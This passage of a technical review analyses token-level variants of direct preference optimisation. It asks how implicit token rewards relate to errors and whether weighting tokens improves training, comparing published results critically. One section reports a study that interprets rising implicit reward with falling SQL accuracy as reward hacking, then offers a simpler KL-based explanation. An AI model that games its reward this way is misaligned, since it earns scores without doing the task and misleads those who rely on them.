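DPO-BMC changes both the data and the loss. GPT-4 first corrects the dispreferred response, using the preferred one as a guide, and the corrected version becomes the new preferred response. The loss then gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two versions, especially those with low probability under the policy. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, DPO-BMC had a reward accuracy of 73.60% and an average margin of 0.74, compared with 72.19% and 0.54 for DPO.

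Those figures are weak evidence about which tokens made a response better or worse, because they use totals over complete responses. A model can rank a pair correctly even if its largest terms fall on the wrong tokens, and a wider margin may only mean that training has moved the policy further. The figures also don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the new data. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, the new data alone raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.0% to 20.6%, while the weights alone raised it to 17.7%. Using both raised it to 22.4%.

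The edits in the corrected responses are too extensive for them to serve as a ready-made test set with errors at known places. Even among the one-sixth of pairs that were most alike to begin with, the edit distance between the two responses fell only from 0.57 to 0.45, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

Database queries are easier to check, because a program can run them. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate questions into SQL, the standard database query language. They show a query that failed to run after DPO, in which an incorrect token had an exceptionally high term. The token did not occur in the training data. The term counted the error in the query's favour, although this too is one example.

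Their other results suggest such errors were not rare. After DPO, 19.6% of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's queries would not run, up from 2.0% before. Accuracy peaked during training, then fell, while the average implicit reward of the model's own queries kept rising. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

Part of the rise has a simpler explanation. If responses are sampled from the policy itself,

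average implicit reward = β · KL(π, ref)

This average can't be negative, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, whether or not the policy's answers improve. The same is true at each position, so the tokens a model generates have positive terms on average, even when they are wrong. The terms are therefore a biased guide to errors in the model's own output, and a fair test should use text from another source, as the salary example did.

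The problem was much smaller when the training responses included reasoning before the query. The average reward then levelled off at about the same time as accuracy, and the share of queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. DPO also improved the accuracy of all ten models tested when the reasoning was included, whereas it had lowered the accuracy of six without it.

### Punctuation and line breaks

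If the largest terms fall on commas and line breaks, they seem unlikely to show what a judge cared about. *Se-DPO* cites Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) as finding that DPO's implicit reward can give such tokens too much importance. It attributes these noisy estimates to an early stage of training, because the ranking of tokens by term size settles only gradually.

The reply is not convincing as it stands. A ranking can stabilise with punctuation still near the top, so the gradual change doesn't show that the punctuation terms shrink. Tracking those terms through a training run would be a better test. Im and colleagues also found that full stops and line breaks were among the most common tokens with extreme log-ratios after DPO, which counts against the reply.

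*Se-DPO* gives some evidence that its method does not simply favour noisy tokens. By the end of training, the tokens it weighted most were no more likely than others to have terms that varied between the last checkpoints. However, a term can be stable and still fall on a token that did not make the response better or worse.

A large term on a punctuation mark is not necessarily a mistake, however. A colon can commit the response to a list, and a full stop can end an answer before a necessary warning. Under the advantage reading, either token could considerably change how good the finished response is likely to be. Counting punctuation marks among the largest terms can't distinguish these cases from noise. To do that, researchers would need to change the punctuation and have judges compare the resulting responses.

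### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

There is also a theoretical reason to expect token terms to follow surface wording. An explicit reward model applies one additional layer to the language model's hidden state at the end of a response to produce a score, while an implicit reward model uses the log-ratio from DPO. Even when both start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, the implicit model usually ranks new responses less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace much of this gap to the implicit model relying more on the particular tokens in a response.

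They calculate how one training step on a pair changes the reward of another response, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states at the end of the new response, the preferred response and the dispreferred one. The words matter only through these hidden states. A paraphrase of the preferred response should have a similar hidden state, so its reward should rise too.

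For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the two hidden states multiplied by a coefficient. If the new response has token a at its position and the training response has token b, the coefficient is

ρ = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − p(a) − q(b) + sum over all tokens v of p(v) · q(v)

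Here p is the policy's next-token distribution at the position of b, and q is its distribution at the position of a. The coefficient is positive when a and b are the same token. When they differ, it can be negative, particularly if the policy gives either token high probability at the other's position.

Suppose that in both contexts the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and "No" 0.05, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. The last part of the formula is then about 0.41. If "Yes" is the preferred answer in training, ρ is 0.41 for another "Yes" but 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49 for "Sure". Training on "Yes" as the preferred answer therefore lowers the reward for "Sure", which means the same but competes with "Yes" for probability at the same position.

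Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses with fixed hidden states. As in the Canberra example, the preferred and dispreferred responses push the logits of all other tokens by equal and opposite amounts. Tokens that never occur as training responses therefore keep their original unembeddings. For a given prompt, any two such tokens still have equal implicit rewards, so the model ranks them with 50% accuracy, counting ties as half. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

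The researchers then trained all the parameters, using longer responses. In a controlled experiment, they asked four small language models whether they agreed with various statements. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the dispreferred ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model reached 100% accuracy on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%. Chance accuracy is about 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' preference between agreement and disagreement when the answers were reworded.

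Tests on ordinary preference data gave less extreme results. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematical problems. For UltraFeedback, they tested new wording by paraphrasing the same responses or translating them into French and Spanish. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
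|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Similar responses | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The UltraFeedback results only partly support the explanation. Implicit models were less accurate than explicit models on the reworded responses, but they were already less accurate on the originals. Rewording lowered their accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did better by almost 10 points, which dependence on wording alone doesn't explain.

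The difference was much larger in mathematics, where implicit models fell from 97.2% to 51.5% on a second set of problems while explicit models remained almost perfect. Razin and colleagues treat this as a change of wording within the same subject, but the second set contains different problems and solutions rather than paraphrases, so something other than wording could have contributed to the fall.

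They also tested a common alternative explanation. Because an implicit reward model is itself a language model, it might have to learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. They trained Pythia 1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit model, but it could not produce a single correct route.

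All of these experiments score complete responses, so none shows that an individual term is in the wrong place. But they suggest a further control for the salary example. Researchers could express the same error in several ways and check whether it stands out each time. "Busted knee" might stand out because those words resemble text in dispreferred summaries, but the same false injury might not stand out when the summary describes it differently.

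### Token terms as step scores

The best results for token terms come from mathematical reasoning, where researchers add them up over each step of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term "implicit process reward model" for models that infer step scores without step labels. Yuan and colleagues, whose proof about running sums of terms appears earlier, built such models from DPO and similar losses. The score of a step is

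step score = sum of the token terms in the step

which is the change in the model's own Q-value from the end of one step to the end of the next.

Labelling individual steps takes a lot of work. Math-Shepherd, a widely used method, automates it by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the correct answer. Eight continuations for each of ten steps means 80 extra samples per solution. An implicit model needs only a right-or-wrong label for the final answer. Yuan and colleagues calculate that Math-Shepherd used about 38.8 times as much computation as a version of their method with a cross-entropy loss, which treats each solution separately as right or wrong. For the DPO version, the ratio was between about 40 and 147, depending on the amount of training data.

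They sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematical problems, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the pairs with DPO. They then used the trained model to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Three models generated these test solutions. They scored each solution by its lowest step score and chose the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct. The first three columns are for choosing among 64 solutions, and the last averages all nine combinations of model and number of solutions.

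| Scoring method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B log-probabilities, no further training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, same training problems | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| RLHFlow step model, Mistral data | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow step model, DeepSeek data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
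| DPO token terms, summed by step | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

The DPO scores had the best average and beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points. Training the model further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not help, and the average over the same nine combinations went from 50.4 to 50.1. Yuan and colleagues caution that better labels or a better training method might still help. The choice of loss also mattered, since KTO, a related loss that uses unpaired answers, averaged only 45.7.

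These results show that summed terms can help choose a correct solution, but they are much weaker evidence that the terms locate the mistake in an incorrect one. The log-probabilities of the original Llama model, which had no training for this task, provided more than half of the improvement over a single solution. After DPO, removing the reference model from the score changed accuracy by no more than one point for any of the three models when there were 64 solutions to choose from. The score was then the policy's log-probability rather than a sum of token terms, so its success did not depend on comparing each token with the reference.

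Better scorers were also not necessarily better at solving the problems. The DPO-trained scorer solved 25.8% of them, down from 45.2% before training. The KTO version was the worst scorer but the best solver, at 46.6%.

*Se-DPO* lists *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), known as PRIME, among the methods that take process rewards from DPO's log-ratio. Better final answers after training on these rewards would show that they are useful, but checking whether the lowest scores fall on the incorrect steps would still require labelled errors.

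### Why ranking can work when single terms mislead

A method that compares solutions by their lowest step score can choose the correct one without locating the error in the other. Suppose an incorrect solution goes wrong at step 3, but its lowest score is −0.4 at step 5. If the lowest score in a correct solution is −0.1, the method chooses correctly, even though the incorrect solution's lowest score comes two steps after the error.

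Adding up many weak signals can also rank two responses correctly when no single token explains the difference in quality. The earlier example had 200 tokens with true terms of 0.01 and noise of 0.05. Comparing that response's total with the total of an equally long and noisy response whose true terms are all 0 gives the right order about 98% of the time. Comparing one random token from each response gives the right order only 56% of the time.

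The totals are much less useful when there is one decisive error. Suppose the noise is the same as before and all the true terms are 0 except that of one wrong token, which is −0.1. The totals then rank the two responses correctly only 54% of the time, and the wrong token has the lowest term in its response in about a quarter of cases. Comparing a response with an edited copy of itself, as in the salary example, is better for finding errors than comparing separately written answers. All tokens before the edit have the same context and exactly the same terms, which removes much of the noise.

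Summing the token terms within each step cancels the changes in value between its tokens, so it does not matter whether the penalty for a wrong number falls on the number's first token or its second. But if only one token's term is informative, including the others adds noise.

Even a perfect step score would not always match a label that marks the step as right or wrong, because the score measures how much the step changes the value of the partial solution. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an incorrect one 0, and β is large, so that this value is close to the reference model's chance of finishing the solution correctly. On an easy problem, a mistake might reduce that chance from 0.9 to 0.1, so the step scores −0.8. On a hard problem, where the chance was only 0.1 before the step, a mistake that makes success impossible scores −0.1. A threshold of −0.5 would catch the first mistake but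 miss the second.

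## Does weighting tokens unequally improve training?

Several methods multiply each token's term in the margin by a weight, so that training concentrates on the tokens that seem to matter. Most beat plain DPO in the papers that introduced them. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens, because many of these methods also change the regularisation, the treatment of length, or the balance between the two responses. There is good evidence that emphasising badly chosen tokens harms training, but less evidence that emphasising well-chosen ones works better than equal weights.

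### The weighted margin

The general form is

weighted margin = (sum over y⁺ of wₜ · token term) − (sum over y⁻ of wₜ · token term)

where wₜ is the weight of the token at position t. DPO sets every weight to 1, and masking frequent tokens sets some weights to 0. If the weights stay constant within a training step, the parameters move in the direction

β · σ(−weighted margin) · [ sum over y⁺ of wₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − sum over y⁻ of wₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

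A token's weight scales the push on that token. It also changes the margin and therefore the pair weight, which scales the push on every token. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" have a weight of 2 and the full stops a weight of 0.5, the margin grows from 0.128 to 0.272 and the pair weight falls from 0.468 to 0.432. The push on the logit of "Canberra" rises from 0.047 to 0.086, slightly less than double, and the push on the full stop after it falls from 0.009 to 0.004.

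A weight acts like a separate β for its token, since the token's term in the margin, wₜ · β · log (π / ref), can be written with βₜ = wₜ · β. A larger weight increases the gradient on the token's log-probability, but a smaller change in its probability is then enough to add the same amount to the margin, so a heavily weighted token does not necessarily end up further from the reference model.

Tokens in the shared opening cancel only if they have the same weight in both responses. Several methods below use different rules for the two responses, so they directly train tokens that could not have affected the judge's choice.

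### Why the normalising terms stop cancelling

In DPO, the term β · log Z(x) drops out because both responses answer the same prompt. *Se-DPO* gives each position its own KL penalty βₜ and solves each position as a separate problem, which leads to

reward of yₜ = βₜ · log ( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) + βₜ · log Zₜ

Here Zₜ depends on the prompt and the text so far, so once the two responses diverge, their normalising terms differ and no longer cancel.

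In the two-token tree with β = 1, "aa" has a reward of 2 and "ba" has a reward of 0. If a derivation treats the first step as a separate problem, that step has no reward, so both first tokens have a term of 0. The second token of "aa" has a term of 0.57, and any token after "b" has a term of 0. The two sums therefore differ by 0.57 instead of 2, and the missing 1.43 is the normalising term for the state after "a".

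The problem in this example comes from solving each position without regard to later rewards, not from unequal weights, since β is the same at both steps. The soft Bellman equation includes those rewards, and its values telescope even if β varies with the text so far. With β at 1 for the first step and 0.5 for the second, the weighted terms are 0.52 and 0.34 for "aa" and −1.14 and 0 for "ba", so the margin is again 2. However, this requires the weight to depend only on the text before the token and to follow the same rule for both responses. Most of the methods below base the weight on the token itself or on which response it belongs to, so they have to correct for the normalising terms or leave them out.

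### TDPO's correction at each position

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, ran into this problem with equal weights. Their method, TDPO, uses Q-values that assume the reference model will write the rest of the response, and such values do not telescope. Subtracting the reference model's average Q-value at each position removes Zₜ and leaves a KL divergence, which a program can compute from the two models' logits:

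TDPO margin = m + β · [ (sum over y⁺ of KL(ref, π)) − (sum over y⁻ of KL(ref, π)) ]

Each KL divergence compares the two models' full next-token distributions at one position.

This margin also grows when the policy moves away from the reference model along the preferred response. Zeng and colleagues did not want to encourage that, so their second version, TDPO₂, blocks the gradient of the sum over y⁺ and multiplies the whole correction by 0.5. The remaining gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference along the dispreferred response. At each position there, it adds 0.5 · (ref(v) − π(v)) times the multiplier to the update on the logit of vocabulary entry v. For "Sydney", this addition is +0.14 times the multiplier, while the ordinary update from the dispreferred response is −0.88 times the multiplier.

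TDPO changes the regularisation and leaves every token weight at 1. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH dialogues and measured accuracy relative to the dataset's preferred responses and the entropy of sampled answers, which is higher when answers are more varied. DPO scored 59.43% with an entropy of 3.196. The version of TDPO that follows directly from the derivation raised entropy to 4.727 but increased accuracy only to 60.08%. TDPO₂, which adds two changes that the derivation does not supply, reached 67.33% and 4.915, so most of the gain in accuracy came from those changes.

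### Weights from other models

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) imagine an ideal dataset in which every token of a response has the same expected reward, so equal weights would be appropriate. Real data differ from this ideal, so they correct for the difference with importance weights, a standard way to use samples from one distribution in place of samples from another. They estimate a token's reward by comparing a model biased towards preferred text with one biased towards dispreferred text. Let s be the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability for the token to the second's, limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. The weight is e^s in the preferred response and e^(−s) in the dispreferred one.

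TIS-DPO builds the contrasting models in three ways. The first uses a single model with opposite prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". The second fine-tunes separate models on the preferred and dispreferred responses. The third, which was the most successful, trains one model with DPO and another with DPO after swapping the labels. For the normalising terms, TIS-DPO uses TDPO's correction, with each token's KL divergence multiplied by that token's weight.

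These weights can shift the balance towards the preferred response as well as redistribute emphasis within each response, because they range from 0.61 to 4.48 in the preferred response but only from 0.22 to 1.65 in the dispreferred one. Giving the preferred response's gradient a larger weight is a known remedy for likelihood displacement. In Liu and colleagues' summarisation runs, the weighted reward of the preferred responses rose during training, whereas with DPO the rewards of both responses fell. Doubling the weight of every preferred token might have had a similar effect without identifying the important ones. The rule also trains the opening that the two responses share. If s is 0.5 for a token there, its weight is 1.65 in the preferred response and 0.61 in the dispreferred one, so the net upward push is slightly stronger than that on an ordinary token with a weight of 1.

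Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose SePO, which uses only weights of 0 and 1, in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. They train a small model with DPO and score every token in the dataset by the log-ratio between the trained model and its starting point. In the main experiments, SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest in each dispreferred one. It then trains a larger model to widen the gap between the average log-probabilities of the kept preferred and dispreferred tokens. This is close to applying SimPO to a subset of tokens, without the target margin. SePO has no normalising terms to cancel because its final loss has no reference model, but DPO's derivation no longer applies.

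In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) run DPO, then train again with weights based on the first model's token terms. A token with term r gets a weight of 1 + α · r in the preferred response and 1 − α · r in the dispreferred one. If a token in the preferred response has a weight below 1, the loss still pushes its probability up, but less strongly. They describe training as lowering the probability in this case, which is incorrect.

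Zhu and colleagues omit the normalising terms. They prove that, for one pair with one label, this does not change which directions improve the fit, because the logistic function always increases and the omitted terms do not depend on the policy. When judges disagree about a pair, omitting the terms changes the optimum. Suppose three quarters of judges prefer y⁺ and the normalising terms add 1 to the weighted margin. The best total is log 3, or 1.10, so the best weighted margin is 0.10 with the normalising terms and 1.10 without them.

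The weights given by the published formula are also very close to 1. With α = 0.5 and the terms from the Canberra example, "Canberra" has a weight of 1.009 and "Sydney" has a weight of 1.06. At β = 0.01, which Zhu and colleagues also used for the earlier model, the same probabilities would give weights ten times closer to 1.

### Weights that change during training

TGDPO's weights come from a finished model, but the ranking of tokens by the size of their terms shifts during training. Se-DPO therefore recalculates the weights at every step from the current policy. It starts with a variance argument. Suppose each token term is a true reward rₜ plus independent noise with variance vₜ. The variance of the weighted sum is the sum of wₜ² · vₜ. Minimising this while holding the sum of wₜ · |rₜ| fixed gives 2 · wₜ · vₜ = λ · |rₜ|, where λ is a constant, so

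wₜ is proportional to |rₜ| / vₜ

Tokens with large, reliable rewards should get the most weight. Since |rₜ| and vₜ are unknown, the method substitutes the absolute size of the token term for |rₜ| and the reference model's entropy for vₜ. A network with 16 hidden units combines these into a weight for each token, and the method scales the weights to average 1 in each response. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4% of training, when the terms are still close to zero.

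The argument has three gaps. Its constraint uses absolute values, so a token in the preferred response with a negative true reward counts as useful signal even though it narrows the margin. The estimate of |rₜ| also contains the noise that the weights should suppress. In the earlier example of 200 tokens with true terms of 0.01 and noise of 0.05, weighting each term by its own absolute size would slightly lower the ratio of the total's mean to its standard deviation, from about 2.8 to 2.7. It would help a little in the example with a single wrong token, where the totals would rank the pair correctly 56% of the time instead of 54%. Finally, the small network learns to reduce the preference loss, not the variance, and that loss falls whenever weight moves to terms that widen the margin.

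*Se-DPO* also reverses the relation between token weights and the KL penalty. It defines a token's weight as β / βₜ, so a large weight means a loose penalty. Its reward formula multiplies the log-ratio by βₜ, which amounts to dividing the token term by the weight, but its loss multiplies the term by the weight. The derivation therefore does not justify the loss, though the loss may still train good models. The paper acknowledges that the normalising terms do not cancel and treats the loss as an approximation, arguing that the fixed average keeps larger weights from increasing the error.

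### Comparing tokens position by position

The methods so far apply the Bradley-Terry model to complete responses, but Nguyen and colleagues apply it to individual tokens. They assume that the token at each position in the preferred response is preferred to the one at the same position in the other response. Their method, TBPO, averages the loss over positions up to the end of the shorter response. It corrects for the normalising terms using either a small network that learns to predict them (TBPO-Q) or an estimate of the KL divergence at each position (TBPO-A).

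Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar loss by moving DPO's sum outside the logarithm:

loss = − sum over positions i of log σ(dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the preferred response's token term at position i minus the dispreferred one's. They call the method ADPO and extend it to units of any size. Developers can split each response into chunks, add up the terms within each chunk and apply the logistic function to the differences between chunks. A single chunk gives DPO, and chunks of one token give the formula above.

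Chunk size controls how soon the loss saturates. Suppose two 200-token responses differ in reward by 0.025 at every position, which makes a total margin of 5. DPO's pair weight is then 0.007. With ten chunks of 20 tokens, each chunk differs by 0.5 and has a weight of 0.38. With single tokens, every position has a weight of 0.49, so the update is still almost as strong as at the start. ADPO's updates therefore stay strong long after DPO's have weakened, which changes the regularisation as well as the granularity.

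Both methods multiply preference probabilities across positions, which does not give a proper preference model for complete responses. If y⁺ is preferred with probability 0.7 at each of two positions, the product gives y⁺ a 49% chance of being preferred overall and y⁻ a 9% chance, leaving 42% unassigned. ADPO also treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the preceding tokens. Those tokens usually differ between the two responses, so rewards that ADPO treats as equivalent can predict different preferences.

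### A penalty on outlying tokens

*TLRS-DPO* keeps DPO's margin and adds a separate penalty for tokens in the dispreferred response that the policy has made more likely than the reference model does. A token's risk is its log-ratio if positive and 0 otherwise, or a smoothed version of this. The method penalises the average risk of the tokens whose risk exceeds a threshold, which is the median risk plus a multiple of the typical distance from the median. The penalty gets stronger during training. Because the penalty is outside the logistic function, it does not fade as the margin grows.

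The threshold can fail in ordinary cases. DPO makes most tokens in dispreferred responses less likely, and the unsmoothed version gives all of these tokens a risk of 0. If they make up more than half of the response, the median and the typical distance are both 0, so the threshold is 0 and every token passes it. The penalty then applies to every token that has become even slightly more likely, including correct words in an otherwise poor answer.

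In tests mainly on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, TLRS-DPO had win rates of 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 64.1% on Arena-Hard, gains of 10.6% and 12.9% relative to DPO's. Randomly reversing 20% of the training labels reduced its performance by only 2.9%.

### How large the gains are

*Se-DPO* used the same setup as Zhu and colleagues for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model, either ArmoRM or PairRM, picked the best and worst for training. The table gives percentage win rates for AlpacaEval 2 (not adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, and scores out of 10 for MT-Bench. "Static" is a version of Se-DPO that calculates its weights once and keeps them.

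| Labels | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | TGDPO | Static | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.8 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| ArmoRM | Arena-Hard | 36.2 | 28.1 | 40.5 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| ArmoRM | MT-Bench | 8.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| PairRM | AlpacaEval 2 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 43.9 | 42.3 | 47.2 |
| PairRM | Arena-Hard | 30.4 | 28.7 | 34.3 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| PairRM | MT-Bench | 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

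Se-DPO leads clearly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard but has the lowest MT-Bench score with either set of labels. With PairRM labels, it scored above 9 on writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. The paper reports no category scores for DPO, so it is unclear how much each ability declined. Even so, the 1.3-point drop in the overall score with ArmoRM labels is a serious weakness in a method meant to emphasise decisive tokens, because a single wrong token can ruin a calculation or a program.

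Nguyen and colleagues compared several token-level methods on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback and Llama 3 8B on a version of it labelled by ArmoRM. These are the average scores:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
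| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

TDPO has a higher average score than DPO on Llama but a lower one on Mistral. On Mistral, TDPO scored 28.65 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while DPO scored 34.87. Without GSM8K, TDPO's average on Mistral would be higher than DPO's. TIS-DPO scores slightly higher than DPO on both models.

Its gains in safety training were much larger. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge answers to harmful requests. The share of safe answers was 74.4% with DPO, 75.9% with weights from opposite prompts, 89.6% with weights from the separately fine-tuned models and 96.7% with weights from the two DPO models. The opposite-prompt version has the same four automatic scores as TDPO on both of the paper's training datasets, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

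### Do the gains come from choosing the right tokens?

To test this, researchers need to change only which tokens get the large weights. They could do so by shuffling the weights within each response, which keeps its total weight and its mix of large and small values the same. None of the published ablations of these methods includes such a test.

The random-weight ablation for TIS-DPO comes closest to testing whether the choice of tokens matters. With all weights set to 1, the share of safe answers was 74.9%, almost the same as with plain DPO, so the KL correction on its own contributed little. Removing it from the full method only lowered the share from 96.7% to 95.3%. With random weights, the share fell to 21%. But Liu and colleagues drew the random values from between −0.5 and 1.5, the limits for the log-ratio s. If they used them directly as weights, about a quarter would be negative,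 and training would push those tokens in the wrong direction. The drop would then show that reversing many updates does harm, and would be weak evidence about random emphasis. Setting all weights to 1 also removes the shift in balance towards the preferred response, so neither ablation isolates the choice of tokens.

SePO provides better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. Yang and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on tokens selected by scoring models of different sizes, keeping the loss and the share of tokens the same. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 13% with a 410-million-parameter scoring model and 1.84 points higher with a 1.4-billion-parameter one. Poor selection by a 70-million-parameter model left it at about 5.7%, barely above the 5.0% before training.

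Good selection, however, did little better than using nearly all the tokens. For Llama 2 Chat 7B, the win rate rose from 8.37% when SePO kept 10% of the tokens in each response to 14.8% when it kept 50%, then stayed at about 14.7% as it kept more. SimPO reached 13.58% on the same model and DPO 7.8%. Most of SePO's lead over DPO here seems to come from a loss that resembles SimPO's, not from leaving tokens out. Selection also works less well on tasks where each step depends on the last. SePO had the best score in only 40% of the comparisons on mathematics and coding, which Yang and colleagues attribute to gaps in the reasoning it trains on.

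TGDPO's results hardly depend on the weights. Zhu and colleagues took the weights from two earlier DPO models, which had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%. The final models scored 42.8% and 43.9% on the same benchmark and had identical results on Arena-Hard. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 also made little difference. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but the results could also be similar because the particular weights contribute little.

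*Se-DPO* argues that token weights must follow the policy, based on a comparison with a static version that fixes its weights after 4% of training. With Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, the static version gained 0.4 to 0.6 points over DPO, while weights that kept updating gained 5.5 to 9.8. This comparison exaggerates the value of updating, because at 4% of training the token terms are small and the network that combines the two signals has had no training. Weights from a completed DPO run would be a fairer control.

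In TBPO's ablation on Llama 3 8B, fixing the correction for the normalising terms at 1 lowered the average from about 70.4 to 68.37. About half of the gain over DPO therefore remains without the correction. The more general loss does not seem to explain that half, since a version that applies it to complete responses averaged 65.72, slightly below DPO. The remaining possible explanations are the position-by-position comparison and the way TBPO handles length.

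### Length and tuning

TBPO drops every token beyond the length of the shorter response. POET makes the same cut before running DPO, and most of its gain seemed to come from the equal lengths. Equal lengths could also explain some of TBPO's advantage. Models trained with TBPO write shorter answers than those trained with the other methods, which Nguyen and colleagues count in its favour. Testing TBPO against DPO trained on the same truncated pairs would show how much comparing individual tokens adds.

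Length explains little of Se-DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. With ArmoRM labels, its answers were about 20% longer than DPO's, but its length-adjusted win rate was 47.4%, against 38.2% for DPO. TGDPO fell behind SimPO after the same adjustment, with 40.1% against 41.2%.

Tuning may matter more than token weighting. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, lowering DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 6.9 points, about three times the further gain from TGDPO. They also report that TGDPO still works well when training continues until the loss levels off, whereas DPO's win rate drops to 30.7% and SimPO's to 4.6%. Weights within a few per cent of 1 seem unlikely to make such a difference, so other training settings may have differed too.

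The Se-DPO paper's baseline scores for DPO, SimPO and TGDPO match those of Zhu and colleagues to the last digit on every model, so the paper most likely copied them instead of training those models again. Differences in software, settings or evaluation could therefore account for part of the gap between Se-DPO and the baselines. On Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, Se-DPO also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. On each of these two models, it beat TGDPO on only one of the two win-rate benchmarks.

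Its results also vary erratically with the length of the warm-up, the initial period in which all weights are 1. On Llama 3.2 3B, the Arena-Hard win rate was 22.1% with no warm-up, 28.8% with the default of 4%, 22.8% with 20% and 25.2% with 50%. DPO, which is equivalent to keeping all weights at 1 throughout training, scored 23.2%. If a short warm-up helped by letting the terms settle and a long one hurt by delaying the weighting, the win rate should rise to a single peak and then decline towards DPO's. Instead, it falls below DPO's at 20% and recovers at 50%. This suggests that chance differences between runs, or sensitivity to the exact setting, can shift the result by several points. The default setting's 5.6-point gain over DPO is no larger than these swings, and only repeated runs with different random seeds could show how much of it is due to chance.
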